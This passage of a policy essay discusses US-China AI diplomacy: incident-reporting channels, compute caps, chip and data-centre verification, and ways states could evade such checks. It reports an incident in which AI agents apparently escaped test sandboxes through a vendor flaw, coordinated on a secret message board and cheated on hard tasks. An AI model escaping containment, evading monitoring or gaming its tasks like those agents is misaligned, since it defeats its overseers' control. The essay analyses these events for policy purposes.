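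The legal route would have been even slower. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, so the deadline would have been 4 August. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state may then share the report with the federal government but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena add that a report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

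Beijing might hear sooner about an attack on a Chinese company, since Chinese network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But those rules seem to be aimed at victims, and a laboratory whose agents had attacked someone else might not think the rules applied to it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes filling such gaps by adapting the country's four-phase emergency system to AI. Developers would report incidents to regulators and cut off access to critically dangerous models, and companies that rent out computing power would watch for AI systems copying themselves onto their machines.

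The channel would have mattered much more if the agents had attacked a Chinese website. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing to a private company, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to American computers, and American officials would have truthfully said they knew nothing. For the first week, the most useful message would have been a question from the Chinese government. Washington would also have needed the power to make every large AI company check its logs within hours.

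Proposals that limit the channel to accidents have a problem, because on the first day nobody knows whether an incident is an accident or an attack by a state. logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary line for shared risks such as malfunctions and stolen models, with attacks attributed to a state handled elsewhere. That is sensible once the cause is known, but until then the line has to accept both kinds of incident. The proposal also recommends keeping the line in routine use, with regular exchanges outside emergencies. This seems right, because officials who already know each other would find it easier to ask about an incident.

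### What a notice would give away

A bare notice could include the dates, the method of entry, the accounts the agents used, and whether any were still active. Chinese officials could search their own networks for the same traces and tell their laboratories to check their sandboxes. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so they would also want to know whether the intruder had altered any files.

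A convincing notice would need more detail. OpenAI's agents ran partly on an unreleased model that was more capable than anything it sold, and a full account would have revealed to China the model's existence and rough capabilities. The agents got out through a flaw in an outside vendor's software, and describing that flaw before the vendor had fixed it would have given another government a way into other networks. Details of OpenAI's monitoring failures would also be useful to a spy.

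In this case, most of the information became public without an official exchange. OpenAI published a 37-page report, METR and Redwood a 91-page one, and Hugging Face its own account with code. Chinese testers can read in these reports, for example, that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their secret message board were among the hardest 22 percent, which suggests that nearly impossible tasks encourage cheating. An official exchange could add OpenAI's unpublished instructions to the agents. Americans could also learn from it whether Chinese laboratories have had similar escapes. KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed any.

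Containment would be a good subject for such an exchange. Each country benefits if the other's laboratories prevent their AI agents from escaping test environments, and advice on isolating those environments doesn't make a model better at hacking. The two countries should not share the attack tasks or the models' scores on them.

The break-in also led to some accidental cooperation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with American models, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that anyone can download. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Washington should not judge a model's effect on security by its country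 of origin alone.

### What a cap on training would count

Suppose the two governments agreed that no developer may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train one model. Computing power is the natural thing to limit because large training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier to detect than software or ideas.

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) it trains on. A model with 2 trillion parameters, all used on every token, would need about 9.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train on 80 trillion tokens, just under the cap.

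Inspectors would start from the chips instead. An Nvidia H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. Reaching the cap would take about 80,000 of these chips running for a year, or 320,000 for three months.

The formula covers only the first stage of training. Developers then improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding good answers, and most of the computing in this second stage goes into producing the attempts. A treaty that left out the second stage would give developers a reason to move their work there. Negotiators would also have to decide how to count the computing used when another model writes the training text, or when a new model starts from an old one. Distillation is especially hard to count, because a small training run can use the results of a much larger one.

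A fixed cap on computing power would also weaken with time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay under the cap and reach a level of performance that would once have taken eight times as much computing power. The governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would require another negotiation.

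### Monitoring chips and data centres

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same idea to AI.

To check a declaration, inspectors need to know whether a training run used as much computing as the developer stated. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method in 2023. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model as it trained, and the developer would keep the data and settings for the whole run. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches. If the developer had described the run honestly, each repeated stretch would end with the model in its recorded state. Inspectors could do this on a sealed computer inside the data centre and take away only a yes or no answer.

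Completeness is harder, because inspectors have to show that no other run took place. They could begin with the factories, since very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Each chip would get a unique ID when it was made, its owner would declare its location, and inspectors would visit a random sample. They could also look for undeclared data centres. With servers and cooling, 80,000 H200s would draw roughly 120 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

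*Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A government that defeated one method might still be caught by another. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and others have never been tested against a determined opponent.

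*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which takes the United States and China as its main example, assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evading verification.

### What a government could hide

A developer that wanted to cheat would probably find it simpler to train an illegal model at a declared data centre than to build a secret one. It could disguise the training as answering customers' questions, which uses the same chips. Monitoring devices could help detect this, because the chips in a large training run exchange far more data with each other than chips serving separate customers do. A developer could also split a run among several smaller sites, though this is slower, or rent chips in a country that had not joined the agreement.

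Chips that are already in circulation are a bigger weakness. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were as fast as H200s and all in one place, they could reach the cap in about seven months. An agreement that tracked only new chips would miss them, and China could not declare them without admitting to the smuggling.

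Inspections would reveal more than whether a country was obeying the cap. American companies would worry about exposing their models and training methods. China would have to reveal how many chips it has and how good its own are, and Washington could use that to judge whether export controls are working. Both governments would want to keep military and intelligence computers out of the count, and each would then suspect the other of training models on them.

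Building the checks into the chips would be hard for China to accept, because most of the best chips are American designs. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring chips that could report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold in China. Neither country would readily trust a monitoring device designed by the other, so they would have to design it together, roughly as their weapons laboratories were starting to do with nuclear storage in 1998.

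A cap on very large training runs looks possible to check, but only with access that neither government is close to granting. An easier first step would be to announce such runs in advance, as some governments do with missile launches. The announcements wouldn't limit training, but inspectors could check them later.

### What scientists have agreed unofficially

Scientists from both countries have already endorsed much of this. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, took part in Shanghai.

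In Beijing the scientists recommended "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its creators. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), asked states to prepare for AI emergencies and support research on independent verification. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. The full text, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests making market access depend on compliance, which would supply the reward or pressure that the official talks lack.

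Little of this has reached official texts. The September 2026 documents do not mention red lines, proof of safety from developers, or verification. The incident channel resembles the Venice idea of emergency preparation, and Xi's calls for human control overlap with the scientists' concerns, but no public evidence shows that the dialogues produced either. The scientists could agree more easily because signing did not require them to give up anything.

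Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged safety research topics by whether cooperation between rivals could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They found verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable. That is encouraging for the fourth kind of agreement, because the two countries could develop the tools before deciding whether to use them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists loss-of-control risks and secure testing facilities among its priorities, though a research priority is not necessarily safe to share with a rival.

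### Could shared fear produce limits?

People who think limits are possible argue that the AI race differs from an ordinary arms race. Winning is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built, and the first victim of an escaped system may be the country that made it, as at Hugging Face. Both countries would also suffer if terrorists or criminals got hold of a powerful model. If leaders come to believe this, each country has a selfish reason to accept a limit, provided the other does too and inspectors can verify that both comply.

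Some public statements suggest that such channels could carry limits on advanced AI. At the White House in September, Xi said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) suggested that the leaders might still surprise people.

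But a cap would also have to suit both sides' ambitions. If the governments set it just above what China can reach, it would bind only American companies. If they set it lower, China could see the cap as a way to stop it from catching up. Washington could try to compensate China by selling it more chips for use in monitored data centres. In November, however, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

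### Risk reduction without limits

Most analysts who favour talks want something smaller. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation. It would cover shared problems such as cyberattacks, unreliable systems and AI help with weapons, but not export controls or access to American models. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a chance of agreement on the most dangerous risks.

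This approach is attractive because both countries can keep competing. In May, Bessent described plans for a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, while calling it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He saw no conflict between the two aims, and there may be none when the goal is to prevent misuse by criminals.

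Even this needs capable institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, with subgroups that include technical officials and companies. The incident reviews are the part most worth copying. The format comes from the military maritime agreement, which has lasted since 1998 but did little to prevent dangerous encounters in its early years.

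Risk reduction does not slow AI development. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, better warnings may only inform the other side after the fact.

### Why some people oppose the talks

Opponents' first worry is that China would learn from the talks, as its weapons scientists did from the laboratory exchange. AI knowledge may be easier to use than warhead knowledge, because a company can test a new training idea within days.

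Limits would also carry the risk that only one side obeys them. American companies face a free press, lawsuits and employees who talk to reporters, so a secret American violation would probably come out, while a Chinese one might not. If the United States slowed down and China did not, it would have given up its lead for nothing.

These are strong reasons to refuse a limit that nobody can check. They are weaker reasons to refuse incident notices, which can leave out technical details, or to refuse to discuss containment failures that companies have already made public. Refusing to talk is also risky, because if an American AI agent ever broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have nobody to ask about it.

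### The United Nations as the forum

China sees its preference for the United Nations as compatible with talks with Washington. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls the bilateral dialogue "an important pathway for advancing the development of AI for good globally".

The best argument for a wider forum is practical. OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government health portal as well as Hugging Face, and Australia would not be included in a channel between Washington and Beijing. A cap on training would need the cooperation of Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and of every country with large data centres to rent. But Taiwan is not a UN member, so the UN would have trouble including the government it would need most. Countries without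 advanced AI would share the risks, so they also have a fair claim to a say in them.

The UN's dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026 showed how hard it would be to agree on limits there. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, in more than 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments prioritised help with building AI capacity, while most other groups prioritised safety. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative, the White House adviser Katie Strickland, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

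The HFC negotiations suggest that the United States and China need not choose between bilateral talks and a global treaty, since an understanding between their presidents helped put HFC limits into one. AI does not yet have a treaty with inspectors, a budget and members used to reporting to it, so the two governments would have to help create one as well as agree on what to limit.
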